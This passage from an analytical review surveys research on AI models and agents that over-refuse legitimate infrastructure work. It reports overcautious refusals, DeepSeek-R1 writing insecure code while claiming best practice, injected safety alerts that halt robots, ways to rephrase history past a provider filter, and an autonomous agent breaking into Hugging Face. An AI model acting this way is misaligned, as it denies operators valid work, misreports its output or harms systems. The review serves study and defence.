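The main objection to a total ban is that it would also block a power company's own security testers, who would make the same request as an attacker. Their work protects the grid, and attackers could switch to a model without the rule. Blocking the testers could leave a serious flaw unnoticed. If we rate that harm at 100 instead of 1, the chance of misuse needed to justify refusing rises from 0.02% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the severity of misuse is not enough to justify a total ban.

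Jones and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that agents would quickly become useless to security professionals if they refused all tests of live or staging systems (copies where developers try out changes before release). They offer their four sectors as a starting point for discussion with policymakers and the industry. However, their proposal makes no exception for an organisation's own staff.

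Their example of a refused login test shows how hard such an exception would be to apply. A user tells Claude Code that they are a security engineer at Wikipedia and need to test a newly changed login process on the staging site. Claude Code refuses because it cannot verify the authorisation and the site belongs to a third party. Jones and colleagues consider this appropriate because their example assumes that the user is an attacker. But a real Wikipedia engineer could have typed the same words, and the refusal would then block a valid task.

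Inspecting the site could confirm that it belongs to Wikipedia, but not that the user works there. Certificate authorities face a similar problem and often ask an applicant to place a particular file on the server. An agent could ask the user to do the same before a security test. This would let most genuine testers through, but also an intruder who already controlled the server.

The always-refuse rule covers only offensive security work, so an agent that followed it correctly would still renew a power company's certificates. But a model trained on the rule might learn to avoid the whole sector. Jones and colleagues did not test routine maintenance, so it is unclear how likely this is.

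### Stated identity in chat

There is better evidence that a user's personal identity can change a model's answer. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 a short biography of the user, followed by a request. Given the same requests for a conservative political position, the model refused 44% of the time if the biography described a conservative and 76% if it described a liberal. But the study kept only requests that the model had refused for some users and not others in an earlier trial, which probably made the effect look larger than it would be in everyday use.

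GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer results are mixed. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, changed one word in the user's description of himself as a male sales executive. Google's Gemma-3-12B refused 7.5 percentage points more often when he said he was Black than when he said he was White. Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused.

This comes close to a matched pair. The stated identity changed how often Gemma did the task, but perhaps not because the model judged the task unsafe. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, across all versions of their prompts, only 38 were outright refusals. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, which a model could reasonably do because the task was to respond to unfinished sentences from Wikipedia.

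Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to adopt an identity, and found that the identity generally mattered less in more capable models. The other two studies described the user instead. There were exceptions to the trend. When asked to rate offensive text, Gemma2-9B refused 13.2% of the time with an assigned identity and almost never without one.

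The task itself had a large effect. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time when asked to rate how offensive a text was, but only 1.4% when asked whether one sentence followed from another. If clients' identities work the same way, a ministry's name would matter most for tasks that are already sensitive, such as security tests, and least for routine work, such as renewing certificates. This is an extrapolation, because all three studies used chat and none varied the user's employer.

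### Refusals that follow a usage policy

A model may also refuse because its provider prohibits the work. The critical-infrastructure section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits users from disrupting systems such as power grids and water treatment plants, gaining unauthorised access to critical systems such as healthcare databases, or interfering with the operation of military bases. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks such documents, reproduces this section as of April.

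These clauses prohibit attacks on infrastructure, but not work that helps organisations run it, such as renewing a military base's certificates. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a revision that takes effect on 12 November 2026 clarifies that the prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such, provided the use complies with the policy. The revision also adds a programme to verify users who do security research that could serve either attack or defence.

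Unlike the always-refuse proposal, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* supports looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. The excerpted rules make no exception for power companies or hospitals, so a utility's own testers appear to be doing permitted work.

Military work is more complicated because some of it involves weapons. The April policy prohibited designing ways to weaponise and deliver weapons, as well as making high-yield explosives, according to another ConductAtlas entry. But Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer. The main policy adds that Anthropic must consider the safeguards adequate. A particular contract might therefore permit a request that breaks the standard terms.

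Applied to four requests, the rules give these results:

| Request | Anthropic's rules | Status of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Renew certificates for a military base | Not prohibited by these clauses | Over-refusal |
| Look for flaws in a power company's system with its consent | Supported | Over-refusal |
| Break into the same system without consent | Prohibited | Follows policy |
| Design a delivery system for a weapon | Prohibited under the standard terms | Follows policy, unless a contract permits the work |

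An agent often lacks the facts that distinguish permitted work from prohibited work. A power company's signed consent or a government contract, for example, may be in files the agent can't access. It could then refuse a permitted test for the same reason it refuses a prohibited one. Terms also vary by provider, so a refusal that follows policy for one model may be over-refusal for another.

FitzGerald and colleagues report high refusal rates on the veterans' questions, and they count every refusal as a failure because every question is legitimate for a soldier to ask. But a soldier who uses a commercial model under its standard terms may not be entitled to help with weapons, even for a lawful purpose. FitzGerald and colleagues have not published the questions, so outsiders cannot check how many refusals followed a provider's policy and how many were needless.

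## Countries, regions and political groups

The client in the certificate job might be based in a disputed region and have hostnames that include the region's name. The main evidence that this could affect technical work comes from code generation, where a model writes a program but takes no actions itself. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China. When the instructions mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, R1 often refused to write any code.

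### The coding test

CrowdStrike put together 50 coding tasks in ten categories, such as cryptography and web development. It kept the tasks the same and changed the system prompt, which always described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers added a type of client, a regional or political label, or both. One version described the client as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

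The 121 settings included one with nothing added. Each of the 50 tasks ran five times in each setting, so every model received 30,250 requests. The labels were irrelevant to the tasks, which makes the design a large collection of matched pairs.

The researchers ran the full open-weight R1 model directly, to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service. For comparison, they reported results for two unnamed Western models and a smaller model trained on R1's replies. The smaller model behaved much like R1, often with larger effects.

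Another language model judged the security of each program on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Compared with a human's scores for 85 of the replies, this judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

The Washington Post published some of the results two months before the company's own post. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats the newspaper's figures, which include the second and last rows of this table:

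| Client in R1's system prompt | Replies with vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline rate. CrowdStrike rounds this up to "almost 50%".

R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong and 61% of those for Islamic State. It did not flatly refuse any other group or region, according to the newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong.

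### Insecure code compared with refusal

After a refusal, the operator knows that the work isn't done and can give it to another model or a person, whereas insecure code looks like finished work. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. The program contained hard-coded secrets, handled user data insecurely and wasn't even valid code, yet R1 claimed that it followed PayPal's best practices. When the researchers removed the description of the client, R1 wrote a secure version.

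A follow-up test used a longer prompt with several political triggers to request a website about Uyghurs. The site worked, with a sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but it did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. Every repeat run produced severe flaws, and 35% of the versions protected passwords poorly or not at all. A football fan club's website had milder flaws, but the company gives no figures for that comparison.

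The hosting company's agent could make a similar mistake by installing the new certificates but leaving the private key readable by every account on the server. Browsers would show no warning, and a script that checks only for the new certificates would mark the job as complete. The completion gap would not reflect the problem unless the test also checked security.

Insecure code less clearly counts as context-induced denial of service, which requires the context to have made the system too cautious. Nobody has shown that caution caused R1's insecure code. The operator still doesn't get the secure code they asked for, and may not find out until someone exploits the flaw.

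### How strong is the Tibet result?

CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about insecure code. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, Uren (2025) calls the finding concerning but suspects that CrowdStrike picked its worst results. CrowdStrike's post gives a rate for Tibet only in combination with an industrial control system, and gives no rates for Taiwan or Hong Kong.

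The earlier figures support Uren's suspicion. Requests involving industrial control systems were the riskiest type even when they named no location, at 22.8%. If that figure comes from the same run as the others, the type of system accounts for 3.8 points of the rise and Tibet for only 4.4.

Each setting had 250 replies, so 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs and 22.8% would be 57. If the replies are independent, the 95% margin of error on the 4.4-point difference is about 7.6 points, so Tibet may have made no difference. The 8.2-point rise over the baseline is just larger than its 7.3-point margin.

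But that rise is only one of 120 possible comparisons with the baseline. If no label had any effect and the true rate was 19% everywhere, the worst of the 120 settings would still typically reach about 25% by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several labels had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

The company probably has data that could settle this. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 other options for the client and nine options for the political label, with "none" counted as an option in each of the last two groups. If the named organisations appeared alone and the other 12 client options appeared with every political label, the total would be 13 + 12 × 9 = 121, which is the number of settings it tested. Tibet would then have appeared in 12 settings with 3,000 replies in total, enough to detect a rise of about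 two points, but the post does not include these combined rates.

Even a real difference would not prove political intent. One explanation in the newspaper report is that R1's training data may have included fewer good examples of software from Tibet than from the United States. Another is deliberate sabotage, which CrowdStrike considers unlikely. CrowdStrike instead suggests emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated behaviour. R1 may have learned to associate certain names with negative things, and so produced worse output when they appeared. To separate the effect of politics from that of thin training data, researchers could also test regions that are just as rare in programming data but not politically sensitive.

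### Planning the work, then refusing it

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In some of the refused Falun Gong runs, it wrote that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, but that it would focus on the technical request. It then wrote a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, before refusing in one sentence. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" and concludes that it must be part of the model, because no outside filter was running.

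That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show that DeepSeek designed a switch. Training may have taught R1 to refuse in its final answers without changing how it reasons beforehand. Chance could also contribute, because a model chooses each piece of its reply with some randomness. If a refusal is about as likely as an answer when the reply begins, R1 will sometimes refuse no matter how good its plan is.

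An experimenter could test this by saving several of R1's plans and generating the final answer many times from each. If the refusal rate stayed near 45% for every plan, the plans would have little influence on the decision. Replacing the group's name in a saved plan would then show whether the name was enough to cause the refusal.

Other research points to training as the source of these refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that R1's censorship of political questions carried over to models trained on its output. An operator who runs such a model on their own servers would avoid the provider's filter but not the refusals.

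### An unsuccessful replication

A forum user, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts to reproduce the result with a collaborator. They tried:

- 20 tasks, run five times each with two of the political triggers and a control, with a model scoring vulnerability from 1 to 5
- a similar test in which the judge answered simpler yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was open to a particular attack
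- ordinary programming problems, to see whether the triggers made R1 worse at coding in general
- 282 problems from a security benchmark that uses fixed rules, instead of a language model, to find flaws.

None of the attempts found a noticeable difference in code quality, but they do not rule one out. The first had only 100 replies per label, which would give a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%. R1's code was also vulnerable 85% of the time even without a trigger, which left little room for it to get worse. The pair had no background in security and point out that the original post omits many details of the method.

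The results on refusal are harder to reconcile. In the third attempt, R1 worked normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong and made control systems for water treatment. It refused only when the prompt also linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike's 45% refusal rate may therefore depend on the exact wording or the kind of coding task.

### Newer models from China

No one seems to have published results from the same coding test for newer DeepSeek, Qwen or GLM models. The evidence on these models comes from asking them political questions, and the results vary widely.

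*InfoOps Bench* (2026) includes 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of requests about the critical ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, compliance dropped by 55 percentage points. By contrast, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6V-Flash refused 0.1% of prompts about politically sensitive images, a lower rate than any non-Chinese model in the comparison. As the title suggests, newer models may give the state's view of a subject where older ones refused to answer.

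The language of the request also matters. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), GLM-Z1 answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English but refused some of the same subjects in Chinese. The study also shows that small samples can mislead. The gap between how the Chinese model Kimi-K2 treated sensitive subjects and others was 88 points with eight prompts, but only 9 points with 32. DeepSeek V3's gap went from 75 points to −3.

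### Political requests about China

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested single requests in chat and found only limited support for the idea that Chinese-developed models as a group have a distinctive pattern of political refusals.

The researchers first compared four Chinese models with four American ones on 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But about 24% of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two labelled groups of four give a difference at least that large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

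A second experiment gives clearer results because it compares each model with itself. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy. Each request appeared in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
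|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models were therefore much more likely to refuse a request about politics in China than the same request about another country. The low refusal rate for fictional places shows that mentioning a place was not enough to cause refusals. The US models also refused more often when the request was about China, but the difference was smaller. They may have treated organising a protest there as riskier for the user, but the experiment does not test this.

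The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people more often (59.7%) than requests to research or write something alone (32.6%). This was true even when the organising supported the government. For apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, organising raised the refusal rate by only 8 percentage points.

When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to about 20. In Chinese, the models also avoided helping, without openly refusing, in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English, and a count of refusals would miss many of these answers.

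None of these requests was technical. Renewing a certificate for a company in Beijing involves no political help, so there is no good reason to expect models to refuse it 86% of the time. The experiment does show that a place name alone can change a model's decision when the task is already sensitive.

### Swapping the user's country

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 chat models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones. In each request, the user asked for help to gain power or to reduce someone else's, for example by winning a licence that a competitor holds. The user's country appeared in the system prompt and the other party's in the request. The researchers then swapped the two countries.

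Swapping the American and Chinese sides, including their allies, changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points. These small biases were in the same direction in US and Chinese models. The swaps had no detectable effect on control requests, which models often refuse but which do not shift power.

However, swapping the two parties can hide a general reluctance towards one side, because both versions of the request include a party from each side. When Martorell and colleagues estimated the effects of the two parties separately, models refused more often if either came from China or one of its allies, even in the control requests. A Chinese client might therefore be refused slightly more often than an American one, though the control requests were also very different from routine server maintenance.

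### The developer's country

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found no evidence that an operator could avoid the problem on biology prompts by choosing a model from a particular country. They gave 19 models protein-design tasks in chat, each with a harmless version about an ordinary human protein and riskier versions about pathogens.

US models refused the harmless versions 22.2% of the time on average and Asian models 16.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.393). Recalculating from the rates in the paper gives a p-value between 0.2 and 0.3, which is also not significant. The test compared only ten US models with six Asian ones, and Weidener and colleagues warn that it could easily miss a moderate effect.

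Refusal rates varied widely within each region, and the choice of model mattered far more than its country of origin. Among the Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless prompts and DeepSeek V3.2 refused none. Among the US models, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and Amazon Nova Pro refused none.

These prompts did not vary the client's country, so they cannot show whether a model would treat clients in Taiwan and Canada differently. They still matter for multi-step agents, because one refusal can stop the whole task. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test by Cai and colleagues in which three of six models, working as agents, refused every protein-design task.

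### Sanctions and region rules

Some refusals based on a country or group are correct. Sanctions can prohibit a company from serving particular people, organisations or territories, and AI providers do not offer their models everywhere. A job that breaks these restrictions is not a valid task, because the operator isn't entitled to have it done.

Islamic State is the clearest example in the coding test of a case where refusal was justified. Helping a terrorist group is a crime in many countries, and Western models also refused these requests. R1 was wrong to accept 39% of them. Its code for the group was vulnerable 42.1% of the time, the highest rate CrowdStrike reported, but this is not evidence of harm to a legitimate client.

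Falun Gong is different because whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on where the operator is. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* notes that the movement has its headquarters in the United States and is not banned in the West. An agent working for a US hosting company would be over-refusing if it declined to renew the movement's certificates, since the company could lawfully do so, but a company in China might not be allowed to renew them.

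Chinese rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that could undermine national unity. A certificate script has no political content, so these rules give little reason to refuse to write one. Sanctions would not justify insecure code either, because if the law prohibits the work, the supplier should not do it at all.

Legal limits usually depend on facts you can't learn from a place name, such as who owns the client and whether a licence permits the work. Suppose the hosting company has two clients in the same region and only one is on a sanctions list. An agent that follows the law would stop work for that client and continue for the other, but if it reacted to the region's name, it would treat both the same way. The hosting company should check a client's status before it accepts the contract and put the result where the agent can read it.

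### Evidence from agents

No published test appears to give an agent the same infrastructure task for clients in different countries, so the claim that a client's location could make an agent fail at such work is an inference from results on code generation and chat.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closest to a real example. The researchers gave an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 harmless requests on politically sensitive subjects, such as news headlines about the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The agent could start a web search, but when the results mentioned the subject, the provider returned an error and the work stopped. This was a case study of one agent, and the requests themselves were about politics, but it shows how sensitive text could interrupt an agent after it has already taken some actions.

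A country label might also change an agent's work without causing a refusal. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote the rules of simulated worlds for robots. In one example, a robot in a human-resources department received an anonymous complaint about a manager. When the label was "USA", every model had the robot pass the complaint to an inquiry and stop, but when it was "USA (Native American)", the complaint had to go through a chain of 16 states.

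When the label changed, every model changed what the robot could do or the process it had to follow. The study treats this as possible bias that still needs confirmation, and the rules were for simulated robots, not server maintenance. An infrastructure agent that planned its work the same way might add several approvals to the certificate job for one country and none for another, and run out of time on the first job without refusing it.

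## Earlier refusals, long histories and outside text

Text that builds up during a job can also make an agent more cautious about later steps. In the certificate job, suppose the agent installs the new certificate on the first load balancer but refuses to restart it because the machine's log still shows last month's break-in. An engineer restarts the machine by hand and tells the agent to continue with the other three. The six remaining steps are harmless, but the agent reads its own refusal before each of them.

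### Planted refusals

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested something similar on agents with simulated tools for managing files, databases, cloud servers and so on. They filled the history with up to 20 harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, and then gave the agent an ordinary task. These are the percentages of ordinary tasks that seven open-weight models refused:

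| Model | No refusals in history | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma4-4B | 15.7 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

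One earlier refusal made little difference, but three were enough to make both Llama models refuse more than 5% of ordinary tasks. Gemma4-4B refused the most throughout, but earlier refusals don't explain most of this, since it refused 15.7% of tasks with an empty history.

The likely cause is in-context imitation. A language model writes text that fits what came before, so if every request in the history ends in an apology, another apology is a natural continuation even when the new request is harmless. Sun and colleagues also saw what looked like imitation when they filled the history with ordinary tasks but replaced each of the agent's replies with a short, agreeable sentence. After 20 of these, Llama-3.1-8B's score on API-Bank, a test of whether an agent makes the right tool calls, fell from 78.9% to 50.4%. They concluded that the model had learned from the history to answer in words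 instead of using its tools. However, replacing the replies with unrelated random text lowered the score just as much, so imitation is probably not the whole explanation.

The researchers wrote the refusals themselves, and a model's own refusals might affect it differently. Each refusal followed a harmful request, and the researchers didn't test the same requests with different replies, so the requests alone could have made the agent wary. That would be partly reasonable, because someone who has just asked for help with 20 frauds is more likely than most to be planning another, but the engineer in the certificate job has asked for nothing harmful.

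The planted refusals also reduced how much work the agents completed. Llama-3.1-8B's API-Bank score fell by 20 points after 20 refusals but rose by 8 after 20 ordinary tasks that it had actually carried out. This 28-point difference, measured in agents using tools, is close to a completion gap. It is also one of the largest differences in the study. Across the seven models, the refusals lowered API-Bank scores by an average of only 2.4 points.

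A history of ordinary work made all seven models more likely to avoid harmful tasks but had almost no effect on average scores. Llama-3.1-8B avoided 5.7% of harmful tasks at the start of a session and 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks. So an agent can become more cautious about harmful tasks during a session without losing its ability to do valid ones.

### Genuine refusals in chat

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used the models' own refusals, but in chat. Nine commercial models received a request meant to provoke a refusal, then a milder question on another subject. This question asked for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain type deserved a particular criticism.

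The earlier refusal made five models significantly less likely to answer the milder question than when they were asked it on its own. The reported falls range from 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points, but the top figure is doubtful. Jordan attributes it to Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 29.8% of the questions when asked directly, so its rate could not have fallen by more than 29.8 points. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 answered more often after the refusal, by 16.8 and 10.7 points respectively.

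The refusal may not have caused all of these falls. When the earlier turn was a harmless factual question on the same subject as the next one, and the model answered it, all nine models still became less likely to answer the next question, by 17.8 points on average. The test had no harmless question on a different subject, so the results can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

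Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply, so the scope of a refusal affects what they do next. A model that has refused to write a long script would contradict itself by writing a shorter version. In a small test of requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, the compliance rate was 11.7 percentage points lower when models had first refused a larger version of the same request.

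If agents behave the same way, the wording of the first refusal could affect the rest of the certificate job. An agent that says it can't restart this machine until someone has reviewed the log can still work on the other three without contradicting itself. If it instead says it can't make changes to this client's systems, every remaining step conflicts with its earlier answer. This is only a prediction, because Jordan's questions were very different from server maintenance.

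### Very long histories

A long history can also make an agent fail without making it more cautious. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that use simulated tools and come in harmful and harmless versions. They used the easiest form of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would mostly be due to the extra text in the context.

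The extra text, or padding, came before or after the task description and was up to 200,000 tokens long in most tests. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent had to ignore.

Hadeliya and colleagues report that models accepting at least a million tokens performed more than 50% worse at 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks, but the detailed results vary by model. With random padding after the task, Grok 4 Fast deteriorated sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and scored zero on harmless tasks at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, but only at 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost just 10 points.

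GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, though the results section reports only that it halved.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks. Its scores on harmful and harmless tasks collapsed over the same range, which suggests that it had lost the ability to do either kind.

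GPT-4.1-nano's results are harder to interpret. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 40%, which is an improvement in itself and does not show that it refused more valid tasks. A similar 35-point rise in refusals of harmless tasks could explain almost all of its 40-point loss on those tasks, but if those refusals did not rise at all, the whole loss would come from reduced capability. The harmful-request figures are compatible with both. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000 but performed even worse, so reduced capability must explain at least part of the loss.

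Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model that can't find its task among thousands of random tokens might respond that it can't help, and an automatic judge could count that as a refusal.

Padding did more harm when it came after the task description than before it. This is a problem for agents, because the instruction usually comes first and logs accumulate after it. But the researchers added their padding in one block and did not test logs or code. GPT-4.1-nano also handled readable text better than random tokens, so 100,000 tokens of real server logs might do less harm than these results suggest.

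### Safety alerts from outside

Outside text can interrupt an agent much sooner. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (April 2026) simulated a household robot controlled by one of four models. Before choosing each of its actions from a list of 25, the model received a picture of the room, its task, the conversation so far and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers inserted short, ordinary-sounding safety alerts into the transcript. They also tested seven system prompts and three ways of delivering the operator's commands and other speech to the model.

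When the system prompt described the audio as trustworthy, the five most effective alerts halted the robot in an average of 67.6% of trials. Describing all audio as unreliable reduced this to 11.7%, but also suppressed nearly all of the models' responses to real hazards.

Even when the robot did not halt, it often failed to continue its task. With the sceptical prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL halted in only 10% of trials but took other unproductive actions in 88%. It usually used up its turn announcing that it had heard the alert and would ignore it. The prompt itself caused much of this delay, since the robot wasted most of its turns even without alerts. The rate of unproductive actions, including halts, was only 31.5 points higher with them.

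The researchers also ran four-turn conversations in which the model could see its earlier replies. With the trusting prompt, Qwen3-VL halted on 87.0% of the turns that contained an alert, compared with 28.2% in single decisions. They suggest that earlier talk of safety makes the model more likely to halt again. But the size of the increase depends on which alerts are compared. Qwen3-VL halted on the five strongest alerts 84.0% of the time in single decisions, which left little room for the conversation to raise the rate.

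The researchers think that two different alerts worked better than one repeated because the models treated them as independent evidence of the same emergency. Under the threshold rule, treating two weak warnings as independent could lead to a refusal. For illustration, suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% and each warning multiplies the odds by five. One warning raises the chance to about 0.5%, and two independent warnings raise it to about 2.4%, just above the 2% threshold for blocking. In the certificate job, an agent could easily count one event twice by treating the report attached to the ticket and the entries in the server's log as separate evidence, when both describe last month's break-in.

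The study's main lesson is that the source of a message and its route to the model matter more than the wording of the system prompt. Alerts in the audio halted the robot in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the operator's commands arrived separately as text, and in 4.9% to 14.0% when the commands also came through the audio. The researchers recommend, but did not test, verifying speakers before their words reach the model and using separate safety systems to detect real emergencies.

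For the hosting company, this would mean sending security alerts to a monitoring system that can check them against the state of the machine. The agent would still have to stop if that system confirmed a break-in, but an old line in a log would no longer be enough to stop it.

### One refused step in the certificate job

The planted-refusal experiment gives a rough idea of the risk to the six remaining steps. After one refusal, Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.9% of ordinary tasks. If each step carries the same risk independently, the chance that the agent refuses at least one of them is

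1 − 0.991⁶ ≈ 5%.

With three refusals in the history, the refusal rate is 5.4% per task, and the chance of at least one refusal across the six steps is about 28%. One refusal may be a minor problem unless it leads to others. But the six steps are much more alike than the tasks in the experiment, and three of them are restarts, which the agent refused to do on the first machine, so the true risk could be higher. It could also be lower for a model that reacts to refusals as Opus 5 did in chat.

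The agent has no good reason to treat its earlier refusal as evidence of danger. It refused because of the log entries, so counting the refusal as evidence would count those entries twice. The engineer's decision to restart the machine is new information, but the agent can use that decision only if it is in the history. Even then, the agent may have to rely on a claim of authorisation.

A later refusal could also leave the job half done. In the long-history tests, a small share of the refusals of harmful tasks came after the agent had used at least one tool. If the hosting company's agent stops after the second balancer, two machines will serve the new certificate and two will still have the one that expires tonight.

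If a provider filter blocked the restart, the operator has to change the conversation history before the agent can continue. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* says to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the filter, or to clear the whole conversation. Otherwise the refusals will continue. The filter's refusal also arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that checks only for errors will miss it.

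Clearing the conversation would remove the refusal, but also the agent's record of its work. The agent might then order a second set of certificates or restart a machine that is already serving customers correctly. The operator could keep the record by deleting only the log excerpt and the refusal, but the agent would see the same entries the next time it opened that log.

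## Which part of the system stops the task

When the hosting company's agent opens the log on the first load balancer, the entries about last month's break-in become part of its history. The agent software sends that history to the model's provider with the next request. Four layers can then prevent the restart. The provider may run a filter on the incoming request, the model may decline the task, and the provider may run another filter on the outgoing reply. If a command reaches the agent software, an approval layer there can still refuse to run it.

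| Layer | What it receives | What it returns when it blocks | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The request, with any logs and files sent along | A fixed message, a refusal code or a weaker model's answer | The material sent, the choice of model, sometimes the level of access |
| Model | The same material | A refusal in its own words, or partial help | The system prompt, the wording, the material, the choice of model |
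| Output filter | The model's reply, including any commands | The same signals as the input filter, perhaps after part of the reply | The same as for the input filter |
| Approval layer (Claude Code's auto mode) | The user's messages and the agent's actions | A denial with a reason, which goes back to the agent | The list of trusted systems, the blocked actions and the exceptions |

An operator needs to know which layer stopped the task to choose a fix. If the log triggered an input filter, a more reassuring system prompt probably won't help much. Deleting the log excerpt won't help if the approval layer denied the restart, because that layer never received the excerpt.

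### Telling a filter from a model

Provider filters often leave a recognisable trace. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of agent runs for these traces. OpenAI's filter returns a message about "limited access to this content for safety reasons", xAI's returns one about usage guidelines, and Anthropic's interface reports "refusal" as the reason the reply stopped. When the model itself declines, the record contains an ordinary reply that explains why. The traces distinguish filters from models, but they don't show whether the filter reacted to the request or to the reply.

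The boundary between filter and model is also becoming less clear. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity safeguard on Claude Opus 5 starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe therefore works while the model is running rather than beforehand. It runs on every request, and anything it flags goes to a second check.

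Some blocks have given operators no signal to look for. In June 2026, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an apology from Anthropic for a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 that users could not see. It was separate from the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic explained that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, but called this "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to add a visible notice and, on the interface that developers use, to give a reason for each refusal.

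### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented real case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, could not use commercial models to investigate an attack on itself. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend.

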